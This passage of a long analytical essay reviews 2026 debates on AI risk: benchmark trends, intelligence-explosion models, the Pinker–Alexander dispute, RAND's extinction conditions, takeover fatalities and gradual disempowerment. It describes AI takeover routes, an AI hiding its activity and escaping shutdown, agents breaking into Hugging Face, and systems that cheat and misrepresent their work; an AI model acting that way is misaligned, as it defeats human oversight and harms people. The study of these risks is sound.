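The seventh point lists data centres and tech companies among the things AI must not control. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans, mentioned in the eleventh point, to automate their own jobs as fast as possible.

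### The predictions and the evidence so far

The joint statement's signatories thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and perhaps also on the ARC-AGI tests, including the third version. None of them would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They expected the world of early 2029 to look basically like that of 2025, with most people still employed and AI unable to discover new science independently.

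Benchmark scores have risen at least as quickly as AI 2027 predicted. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5%. On 3 September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI can improve another model by further training, is closer to the work of an AI laboratory. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gives scores of 9.9% for a model from September 2025, 23.2% for the leader in March 2026 and 44.7% for the leader in August. That progress is fast, but the leading score is still less than half the maximum.

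The length of the tasks that AI can complete has also grown. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. This was about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that task length was doubling every four to four and a half months.

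An AI that succeeds half the time is still far less reliable than a travel agent. If booking a flight takes ten steps and an AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it will book the right flight only 60% of the time. To reach 99%, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems in 2026 still sometimes disobey instructions, cheat and misrepresent their work. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. These findings don't measure flight booking directly, but they fit the prediction that AI would combine high scores with strange failures.

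Outside the AI companies, the effects have been small. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although executives may not notice small gains, and the past three years are a poor guide to the effects of agents because they include 2023, when models were much weaker.

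The prediction about science looks the most likely to be wrong. According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems working on their own have already produced better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research. An automated pipeline also wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. These are modest discoveries, but 2029 is more than two years away.

The *AI 2027* writers moved their own forecasts later after publishing the scenario. Between publication and the joint statement, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI moved from 2028 to 2030, Lifland's from 2031 to 2035, and Larsen's from 2031 to 2033. They attributed the change to events since publication and to improvements in their forecasting model. So by November 2025, before most of the benchmark gains described above, all three thought the scenario's pace was possible but faster than they expected.

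### Has an intelligence explosion begun?

In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that AI industry leaders believed AI was beginning to speed up its own development. The best available estimates suggest that AI is helping a lot with AI research, but that this acceleration can't yet sustain itself.

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September, has an unusual range of signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven progress that fits years of advances into months or less. They argue that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost about as much to run as today's, one leading developer could run enough copies to match at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that such companies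 now employ. These copies would make AI more capable and cheaper to run, which would enlarge the workforce again.

The main force in the other direction is that discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe the balance with a number, *r*, which measures how much progress results from a given growth in research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would slow down if *r* were below 1, continue at a steady rate at exactly 1, and accelerate above 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

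Many things could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and nobody knows whether their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. A training run can also take three months or more, however capable the AI that planned it.

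Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper appeared two weeks earlier, estimate whether AI is already useful enough to keep the acceleration going without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition is

(return to research) × (productivity gain per index point) × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1.

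They set the return to research at 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research about 2.7 times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

The actual gain per point seems to be smaller than 15%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive, a compounded gain of about 9% per point. A 15% gain per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, though they also think the gain per point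 has been rising.

Their conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. They mention one estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, rather than three times. At that rate, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would be about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would exceed it. But if Claude only doubles engineers' productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is too low at either rate of algorithmic progress. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research spending and how fast their algorithms improve.

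Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are probably approaching it. This is compatible with their more dramatic calculation, which starts from full automation. The two papers differ about the return to research. If the return were exactly 1, progress would be steady, not explosive, even after full automation.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds a limit that does not depend on these estimates. Suppose each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes half as long to build, starting at four months. The generations would take 4, 2, 1, ½ months and so on, and capability would become infinite after eight months. But if no generation can take less than one month, capability would double every month once it reached that limit, which is still extremely fast. Capability can therefore become infinite in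 a finite time only if the time needed to build a generation shrinks rapidly towards zero.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration. Narrow acceleration would mean that AI improved quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as optimising code, but remained mediocre at messier work. This would explain how AI can write over 80% of the code that Anthropic approves while most executives notice no effect. It is also the most likely way for both forecasts to be partly right. Narrow acceleration could be dangerous even if economic growth stayed slow, because hacking is among the tasks that AI can practise and check quickly.

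For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of AI companies. The staff see more of the evidence, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

### Resilience or restriction

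Narayanan and Kapoor want resilience to be the main protection against catastrophe. They think society should be able to absorb attacks and accidents, rather than rely on keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. For example, a hospital could keep its emergency ward running without its computers, and software companies could use AI to find security holes before criminals do. Resilience also works when the danger comes from something nobody thought to restrict. If AI spreads slowly, each failure is small enough that people can learn from it and prevent the next one.

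Resilience is weaker where attack is faster than defence. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. In computer security, AI can speed up both attack and defence. It would therefore be reasonable to rely on resilience more for cyberattacks than for engineered pandemics. Resilience offers little protection against a superintelligence that leaves people no chance to recover.

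Someone who expects an intelligence explosion has more reason to restrict AI before the damage is visible. Chan and colleagues propose that policymakers consider safety requirements for continued development, powers to pause particular research in data centres, and rules that keep some automated research on isolated networks. GovAI's summary of their paper also mentions a limit on how fast capabilities grow. Some AI workers also want restrictions. IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

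Chan and colleagues acknowledge that restriction has its own dangers. It would delay medical and scientific benefits, and a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, restriction would do this harm to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway.

The two sides agree more on policy than on forecasts. Both want audits, whistleblower protections and governments that understand what is happening inside AI companies, and nearly all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favoured transparency. Governments could therefore require companies to report the numbers in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation now, and prepare restrictions to use if the gain per point approaches the threshold. The restrictions would have to be ready in advance, because an intelligence explosion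 could happen faster than legislators could pass a law.

### Where the dispute turns on words

The disagreement includes forecasts about how quickly AI will spread through firms and whether automated research will accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this becomes more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. *AI 2027* would become less plausible if AI took over nearly all AI research tasks and progress hardly sped up.

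Other parts of the dispute are conceptual. Chan and colleagues would count a tenfold acceleration as an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, so the same events could count as an explosion for one team and not for the other. The term "strong AGI" causes a similar problem. *AI 2027* could apply it at once to a system that passed every test its developer could devise but had never worked outside the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so they would wait to see what the system could do in hospitals, courts and factories. For extinction risk, it would be more useful to ask whether the system could get out of the laboratory and stop people from switching it off.

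## Pinker and Alexander on what intelligence is

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather regulate power than talk about intelligence. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, makes a more basic objection, that people who fear superintelligence misunderstand what intelligence is. In the autumn of 2026 he argued about this in public with Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*.

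### A challenge, two letters and an essay

On 20 September Alexander, frustrated by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, comparing the challenge to a duel and saying he would fire his pistol into the ground. He thinks formal debates reduce a complex issue to two options, reward put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. The muddled vote at the Munk Debate on AI supports him. He also said people should bet on predictions they can verify, not on how an audience will vote.

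Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that debates are a poor way to find the truth, and said he had wanted one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable. Alexander had accused him of spreading personal attacks, such as the claim that people fear AI because they are male or paranoid. Pinker says he attacks ideas, not people, but in a statement in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he accused the people who worry about AI of a "bad epistemic habit" and mentioned the communities they belong to, neither of which affects whether they are right.

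Pinker's longest answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), came on 23 November. It begins with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI kills everyone, and reports that Alexander has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Four days later, Robbins (2026) judged the debate in Ayn Rand's voice in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. Robbins's Rand finds that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it, so they disagree only about the nature of AI.

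### Mechanisms or a quantity

Pinker first argues, in a passage Alexander quotes in full, that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals through dull people, clever people and AI to omniscience. Pinker thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

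Pinker had explained this more fully in an essay that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published with a reply in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022). Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The same basketball strategy can be smart if a team wants to win and stupid if it wants to lose, or smart under professional rules and stupid under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build "just better and better gadgets". His definition is close to Bostrom's. He also says that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent and has to come from outside, so he has no obvious disagreement with the orthogonality thesis.

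But Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow from his definition. A person is a mechanism too, and the same person can play basketball, read a contract and fix a tap. Suppose we test two systems on ten tasks. If one does better on all ten, it is more capable however we weight the tasks. If it does better on seven and worse on three, the ranking depends on which tasks we care about, and Pinker's objection applies.

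Alexander relies on the first kind of comparison. He says GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will overtake people. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good argument for any particular ceiling, including one just below human level. But if nobody knows where the ceiling is, it could be low. Comparing models with people is also harder than he makes it sound, because today's models are far better than people at some things and worse at others.

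Aaronson (2022), in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the sequel to the 2022 exchange, gives a better reason to expect a high ceiling on intelligence. The human brain had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy, and it was never selected for skill at algebraic number theory. It would be surprising if a brain that evolved under those limits were near the best that physics allows.

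### A faster Einstein

Aaronson admits he can't define superintelligence, so he gives an example. He imagines an AI that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. If it started with what Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. He then adds thousands of copies, along with equally fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen. Aaronson thinks they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth, and that most of us would call them superintelligent.

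Pinker answered that Einstein was not brilliant at everything. In the early 1950s Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity from destroying itself, and a faster Einstein would have given the same advice sooner. He also argued that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of theories, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten bits more complex, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Scientists, however fast they think, also still have to wait for particle accelerators and clinical trials.

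Aaronson replied that his AI would be a copy of Einstein, so it would already be as good as Einstein at finding promising theories. That deals with the exponential search but not with the waiting, so the steps that nobody can speed up would still limit the pace, as in automated AI research.

The limit that Pinker describes matters more in some fields than others, so it protects people better against some routes to extinction than others. Mathematicians don't need laboratories. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, found with an average of about three hours of computing per question. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) adds OpenAI's warning that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. Hacking also requires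 few slow experiments, because a computer under attack responds at once. Designing a new plague probably does require them, as Collier argued about the stories from MIRI.

### Is superintelligence like a superpower?

In the 2022 sequel Pinker compared superintelligence to a superpower. He argued that although we can define superpowers and would recognise Superman if we met him, no single advanced physiology produces flight, X-ray vision and the rest, and nobody could reach one by taking ever more steroids. Machines will fly and see X-rays, with a different technology for each. He said that by calling superintelligence incoherent he meant that nobody could physically build it.

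Aaronson pointed out that we could recognise a perpetual motion machine if we saw one, although physics rules it out, whereas a square circle makes no sense. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, Pinker is making a prediction about engineering that needs evidence. Physics provides no obvious evidence for it, because brains already do everything that people do. Aaronson asked whether Pinker thought machines would take thousands of years to do everything important better than we can, or would do so sooner but still be mere tools.

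Pinker could reply that he accepts that a better machine is possible for each task and rejects only the idea of one substance that powers them all. That position is coherent, but he would be conceding most of what matters for extinction risk, since a collection of better machines could also be dangerous.

### What g does and doesn't show

Pinker has defended IQ tests, so the blogger Sarah Constantin asked him why general intelligence should make sense in people but not in AI. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number called *g*. It is the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between people as possible. If five tests each had a correlation of 0.5 with every other, this average would account for (1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 5 = 60% of the variation, compared with only 20% if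 the tests were unrelated.

Pinker answered that *g* describes differences among people and has nothing to do with AI. He compared it to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with powerful engines often have good sound systems, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work. He added that since the 1970s simple programs have beaten people at some parts of IQ tests, such as remembering strings of digits, but this did not help anyone cure cancer.

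Alexander thinks the pattern extends well beyond people. He cites evidence of a *g*-like factor in rats, work on primates by Reader, Hager and Laland, and a study by MacLean and colleagues that he says found something similar in birds. He suggests that the general factor across species may depend on something as simple as the number of neurons. He says the AI models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills.

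The animal studies are good evidence that a general factor isn't unique to humans, but AI systems could still lack one. *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a LessWrong post, argues that human abilities are correlated largely because almost all of us have the same basic parts, including working sight, memory and language. Animals with brains also share much of their basic design through common descent. AI systems can vary much more. The post describes one that could mine diamonds but not build a house, because it could not see well enough.

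The comparison between models has a different weakness. GPT-6 may be better than GPT-2 at everything because developers worked on all those skills, not because one hidden quality improved. A new car likewise has a better engine, brakes and radio than a car from 1950 because engineers worked on all of them. Gains in skills that nobody trained would be much stronger evidence of a single quality, but such skills are hard to find because developers train models on so many texts and tasks. Pinker's opponents can reply that the newer model is still more capable.

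In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Richard Hanania suggested to Pinker that years of answering bad objections to *g* had led people to imagine a single scale of intelligence for every species and machine. That may explain why some people believe in such a scale, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### How many abilities would a takeover need?

The argument for extinction risk doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence. Carlsmith's APS systems, for example, have to beat the best humans only at some tasks that bring real power. Hacking, persuasion and making money might be enough, even if the AI could not tell a joke or recognise a cat. It could also use other programs for the things it does badly, much as people use calculators.

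But a common factor would affect how soon the abilities arrive together. Suppose a takeover needs five abilities, and each has a 50% chance of exceeding human level by a certain year. If they always improve together, the chance that an AI has all five by then is 50%. If they improve independently, it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, and people would probably first meet machines that were dangerous in some ways and incompetent in others, and would have time to learn from their failures. This is a better reason for hope than the claim that superintelligence makes no sense. But independence also means that an AI might become superhuman at hacking well before it became good at judging what people would want.

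The idea of an intelligence explosion depends more on abilities improving together. AI that speeds up AI research will produce a general superintelligence only if the improvements spread beyond the tasks it practises. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, with rapid progress in code and little elsewhere, which is roughly what Pinker should expect.

### Pinker's forecasts about language models

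Alexander accuses Pinker of having doubted at every stage since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that language models would get much better. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that GPT-3 could not reliably add one trophy to two trophies. When Alexander predicted that larger models would avoid such mistakes, Pinker wrote, "Perhaps, though I doubt it". In 2023 Pinker observed that the models of that time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially.

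These forecasts did badly. GPT-4 could add up the trophies. The length of task that METR measures has since grown exponentially, doubling every few months. In 2022 Pinker also said that nobody used GPT-3 to answer email or write an article or legal brief, except to show off the program. Many people now use its successors for all three. Aaronson had said that by the end of the decade we would learn whether language models could produce original mathematical proofs, and we seem to have learned this early, from OpenAI's results.

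Pinker has admitted some of this. Even in 2022 he said that the models had shown his intuitions about what a large network could do to be wrong. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports, in *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, that he acknowledged in his letter to Alexander that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to be so reckless.

Pinker's theory has held up somewhat better than his forecasts. He thought larger training sets could not fully make up for the lack of a model of the world. Since GPT-3, developers have not only made systems larger but also trained them by trial and error on tasks and connected them to search engines and other tools, so we can't tell how far text prediction alone would have gone. But people who want to know whether AI will become dangerous care what developers can build by any method, and on that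 question Alexander has been the better guide.

### Safety without doom

Pinker supports AI safety but separates it from predictions of doom. IT之家 reports that the risks he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. He wants careful safety engineering based on independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he thinks doomsday stories don't help. His favourite example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that destroys humanity to make more paperclips. He says this story confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate and assumes that an AI would single-mindedly pursue one goal.

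Russell replied that a machine needs no desire for dominance to come into conflict with people if they can interfere with its task. Pinker's objection to the single goal is stronger. As he notes, people have many goals that limit one another, and an AI that also cared about honesty and human welfare would have reasons to leave us alone. The paperclip story omits those reasons. However, people could still obstruct most of an AI's many goals, so the number of goals matters less than whether the right ones are strong enough.

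Pinker's list of AI dangers has changed since 2022, when he wrote about mass unemployment, unfair sorting of people and systems designed to deceive. He compared AI hazards to falls, fires and drownings, which need different precautions and no general theory. His list now includes bioterrorism and poorly constrained agents, which are much closer to what the concerned worry about, although he still rejects their conclusion.

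Pinker's comparison suits many AI hazards. A laboratory that screens orders for dangerous DNA makes a plague less likely whether a terrorist or a rogue AI places the order, and it can do this without first settling what intelligence is. But a capable agent might look for gaps in the safeguards, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, whereas a fire doesn't look for the one room without a sprinkler. The concerned also expect human control, one of Pinker's safeguards, to fail against a sufficiently capable AI. Ordinary safety engineering may be all we need if he is right about the limits of intelligence, but it can't be used as evidence that he is right.

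Pinker and Alexander differ less on policy than their tone suggests. IT之家 reports that Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. A person can support slowing AI without expecting extinction, though someone who puts the risk at 20% has much more reason to accept the drawbacks.

### Whether wanting requires a mind

The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu raises a different conceptual objection in the online magazine The Hinternet. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes sense only if machines will really want things. He says people like them used to predict that AI would develop bad intentions, but have quietly retreated to insisting that it makes no difference whether AI has intentions at all. When Yudkowsky and Soares discuss whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, they answer, "That's between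 you and your dictionary." Smith-Ruiu replies that whether a machine is conscious, and whether it wants anything, affects what we should predict it will do.

The charge of a retreat is doubtful, at least for the concerned in general, since Bostrom's sand-counter of 2012 already needed no feelings.

Behaviour directed at an outcome is enough to make a machine dangerous to anyone in its way, even if the machine has no desires. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Stockfish will protect its king whether or not it experiences anything, and a player who ignored its threats because the program has no real desires would lose. A heat-seeking missile also follows a plane without any desire to hit it.

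This answer leaves out that a system can pursue a goal in one setting without pursuing it elsewhere. Stockfish has been far better than any human chess player for years, but it tries to win only by choosing moves. It has never tried to take over a data centre to calculate more deeply or to stop anyone from closing the program. Smith-Ruiu's supporters could say that a creature with real wants is different, because it can carry a desire from one setting to another and find new ways to satisfy it. If only conscious beings could do this, consciousness would matter a great deal to the forecast.

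A simpler explanation is that Stockfish has no information about data centres and no way to act on them. Its designers gave it a model of chess positions and a choice of legal moves. An AI agent that can read, write code and use the internet can learn about and act on much more of the world. The break-in at Hugging Face was real whether or not the AI agents that carried it out were conscious. Pursuing ambitious goals for years in a changing world may still require something like a mind, but nobody has shown this, and nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine.

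### A bet they could make

Pinker asked for bets on verifiable predictions, and his disagreement with Alexander could supply some. An independent group could choose a hundred varied skills, keep the list secret from developers, and test each new generation of models on them. Alexander should expect most of the scores to rise together. Pinker should expect them to rise mainly for skills that resemble something the models were trained on. A similar test of Smith-Ruiu's objection could measure whether an agent given a goal in one setting keeps pursuing it when the setting changes.

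Such tests would not settle what to call a machine. Suppose that in 2035 one does every job better than the best human expert, using thousands of separate mechanisms that its engineers understand. Alexander would call it a superintelligence. Pinker could call it a large collection of gadgets, and Smith-Ruiu could add that it wants nothing. All three might still make the same predictions about what it would do the next day.

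## Whether losing control would mean extinction

Even if people could no longer stop or correct a powerful AI, humanity might not go extinct, and some of the people who worry most about AI expect survivors. The outcome depends on how hard it is to kill every human and on how long machines will need people.

### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in 2025. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article, Michael Vermeer explains the project, which he proposed and worked on with an engineer and a mathematician. Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for scenarios that would prove them wrong. They asked only whether an AI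 could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team examined nuclear war, disease and climate change. They concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched every nuclear weapon in the world, and that ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, such as the polar regions. But they found extinction through disease plausible, and they thought an AI that deliberately heated the planet could in principle make all of it uninhabitable. Their hypothesis therefore held for nuclear war but not for disease or climate change.

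Killing everyone is much harder than causing a catastrophe. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99996% of today's 8.2 billion people to leave fewer than 3,000. The last survivors would also be the hardest to reach, because many would live in remote places or have isolated themselves as soon as they heard the news.

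Vermeer's team decided that an AI would need to meet four conditions:

1. It has the objective of causing extinction.
2. It controls the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It can persuade people to help, and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It can carry on without human support, because society would collapse before the last survivors died.

An AI that did not meet all four requirements would not cause extinction, so the team concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident. But they thought someone might build an AI that met all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer still opposes halting AI development, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain. He recommends work on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics, all of which would be worthwhile even if AI posed no threat.

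The study is a good reason not to treat "catastrophe" and "extinction" as the same forecast. It is less informative about what would happen after people had lost control. An AI that ran the factories, power stations and armies would meet the second condition and would no longer need to hide. If machines also maintained everything, it would meet the fourth, and it could take centuries to do the rest. That would leave only the first condition, which the concerned say is not necessary.

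### Death as a side effect

The forum post *But why would the AI kill us?* tries to explain why an AI truly indifferent to people would still destroy all sentient life on Earth. People have wiped out many species without meaning to, for example by turning forests into farms. Likewise, an AI might use up or spoil what people need to survive while pursuing something else.

Waste heat is one way this could happen. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines ran on fusion power, and their energy use started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, it would reach about 20,000 terawatts after ten years, enough to warm the planet by roughly 10°C on a simple estimate. After 12 years the warming would be about 35°C. Nobody would have set out to kill anyone, so RAND's first condition would not hold, but few people could survive outside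 artificial shelters.

A critic can answer that such an AI would have better places to build. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so an AI that could work in space would lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. Even a slight concern for people might be enough to make it spare the planet. The main drawback would be delay, since the AI would have to start with the Earth's materials and might not want to slow down to keep the planet habitable.

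Ryan Greenblatt, who is among the concerned, expects that if misaligned AI took over, it would kill a large fraction of humanity, but he thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He gives this view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and he calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

### How long machines would need people

Critics also argue that an AI economy would depend on human work. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) collects several versions of this hope. For example, the economics writer Noah Smith thinks most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every task, because the supply of AI will be limited.

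Suppose an hour of AI time produces either 100 chip designs or 20 repairs, and an hour of human work produces either one design or two repairs. The AI gives up five designs for each repair it makes, while a person gives up only half a design. Economists say that people have a *comparative advantage* in repairs, so the AI does better to keep designing and pay people to do the repairs. But Smith himself notes an exception. If energy can be turned into computing, the AI might do better to starve people and use the energy to make more AI. If the resources that keep a person alive for an hour could run the AI for 12 minutes, the AI would make four repairs with them, while the person would make only two.

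Mohseni ties the end of this dependence to AI that can do all the work people do and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing, but gives no date. If new tasks for people keep appearing, the dependence may never end. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that industries change slowly would expect it to last for decades, while someone who predicts superintelligence by 2030 might expect it to last only a few years.

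The model in Mohseni's paper shows when trade stops protecting people. Suppose people need 10% of the world's resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for them can gain from giving them that 10% only if it would achieve less than 90% as much alone as it could with their help. If it could achieve 95% as much alone, it would lose by giving up the 10%. Whether it gains depends on how well it can manage without people, not on its general capability.

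Bargaining can also leave people worse off without any fighting. A shopkeeper who pays a gang for protection does better than if the gang burned down the shop, but worse than if the gang had never come. Promises offer limited help, because an AI that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it will keep to today's terms once it no longer needs anyone. Mohseni cites an opposing argument from the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. That may be true of deliberate attacks, but it doesn't apply to harm from waste heat.

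Once people had no leverage, their welfare would depend on how much the AI cared about it. In the simplest case of the model, where the AI needs nobody and has all the bargaining power, people stay as well off as before only if the weight the AI gives to their welfare is greater than

κ ÷ (κ + s/e),

where κ is how much the AI could achieve for its own goal with all the resources, s is 1 divided by the share of resources that people need, and e is about 2.718. If people need a tenth of the resources, s is 10. The required weight is then 21% when κ is 1 and 96% when κ is 100. This is why Mohseni concludes that an AI with insatiable goals would eventually have to be almost perfectly aligned.

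In the same formula, if the AI could use all of the Sun's light and people needed only the Earth's share, s would be 2.2 billion, and with κ at 100 a weight of about one in eight million would be enough. A more capable AI would still need a larger weight. The argument that sparing people would take only a tiny share of the Sun's light is therefore reassuring only if the resources an AI can reach grow faster than the use it can make of each unit. Mohseni also warns that a particular weight means little without a choice of units. The model's standard is the prosperity people had before AI, not bare survival.

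### Gradual disempowerment

In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people would lose their leverage over institutions without any AI seeking power. AI would replace people in one role after another, including management, art and even companionship. Strikes would then no longer stop production, and AI-generated news and entertainment would shape what voters want. Eventually institutions would keep working, perhaps better than ever, but would stop serving people, who could no longer change them.

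For extinction to follow, these institutions would also have to give the land and energy that people live on to something else. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger among the concerned, argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that this would happen by default even if each AI did what its user and developer wanted, and that people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

The main reason to doubt this ending is that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with a takeover or coup, which powerful AI systems or people would be working to bring about, and where the danger may become obvious too late. The post adds that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, because people are selfish and often incompetent. Better advisers might give them more effective control over their situation, much as patients benefit from listening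 to a good doctor.

The concerned can reply that an AI may be aligned with a company or ministry that serves people less faithfully than it appears to. Having time to respond also helps only while people still have some leverage. A general strike that could change the law early in the process might have no effect at the end.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a related objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as organised resistance. People also react to what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless might revolt long before it could. This makes a smooth slide into powerlessness less likely, but it does not guarantee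 a good outcome, because a government with loyal machines might win the conflict.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes another slow route in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The paper separates *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event caused by a superintelligence kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects, from *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Institutions break down in the accumulative scenario, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario they keep working but no longer serve humans.

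Her example is set in 2040. Fake news has made public discussion almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices have given criminals a way into other systems. Then AI-driven cyberattacks cut the power on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered within about a month, but in this one markets crash, people riot, and distrusted governments fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

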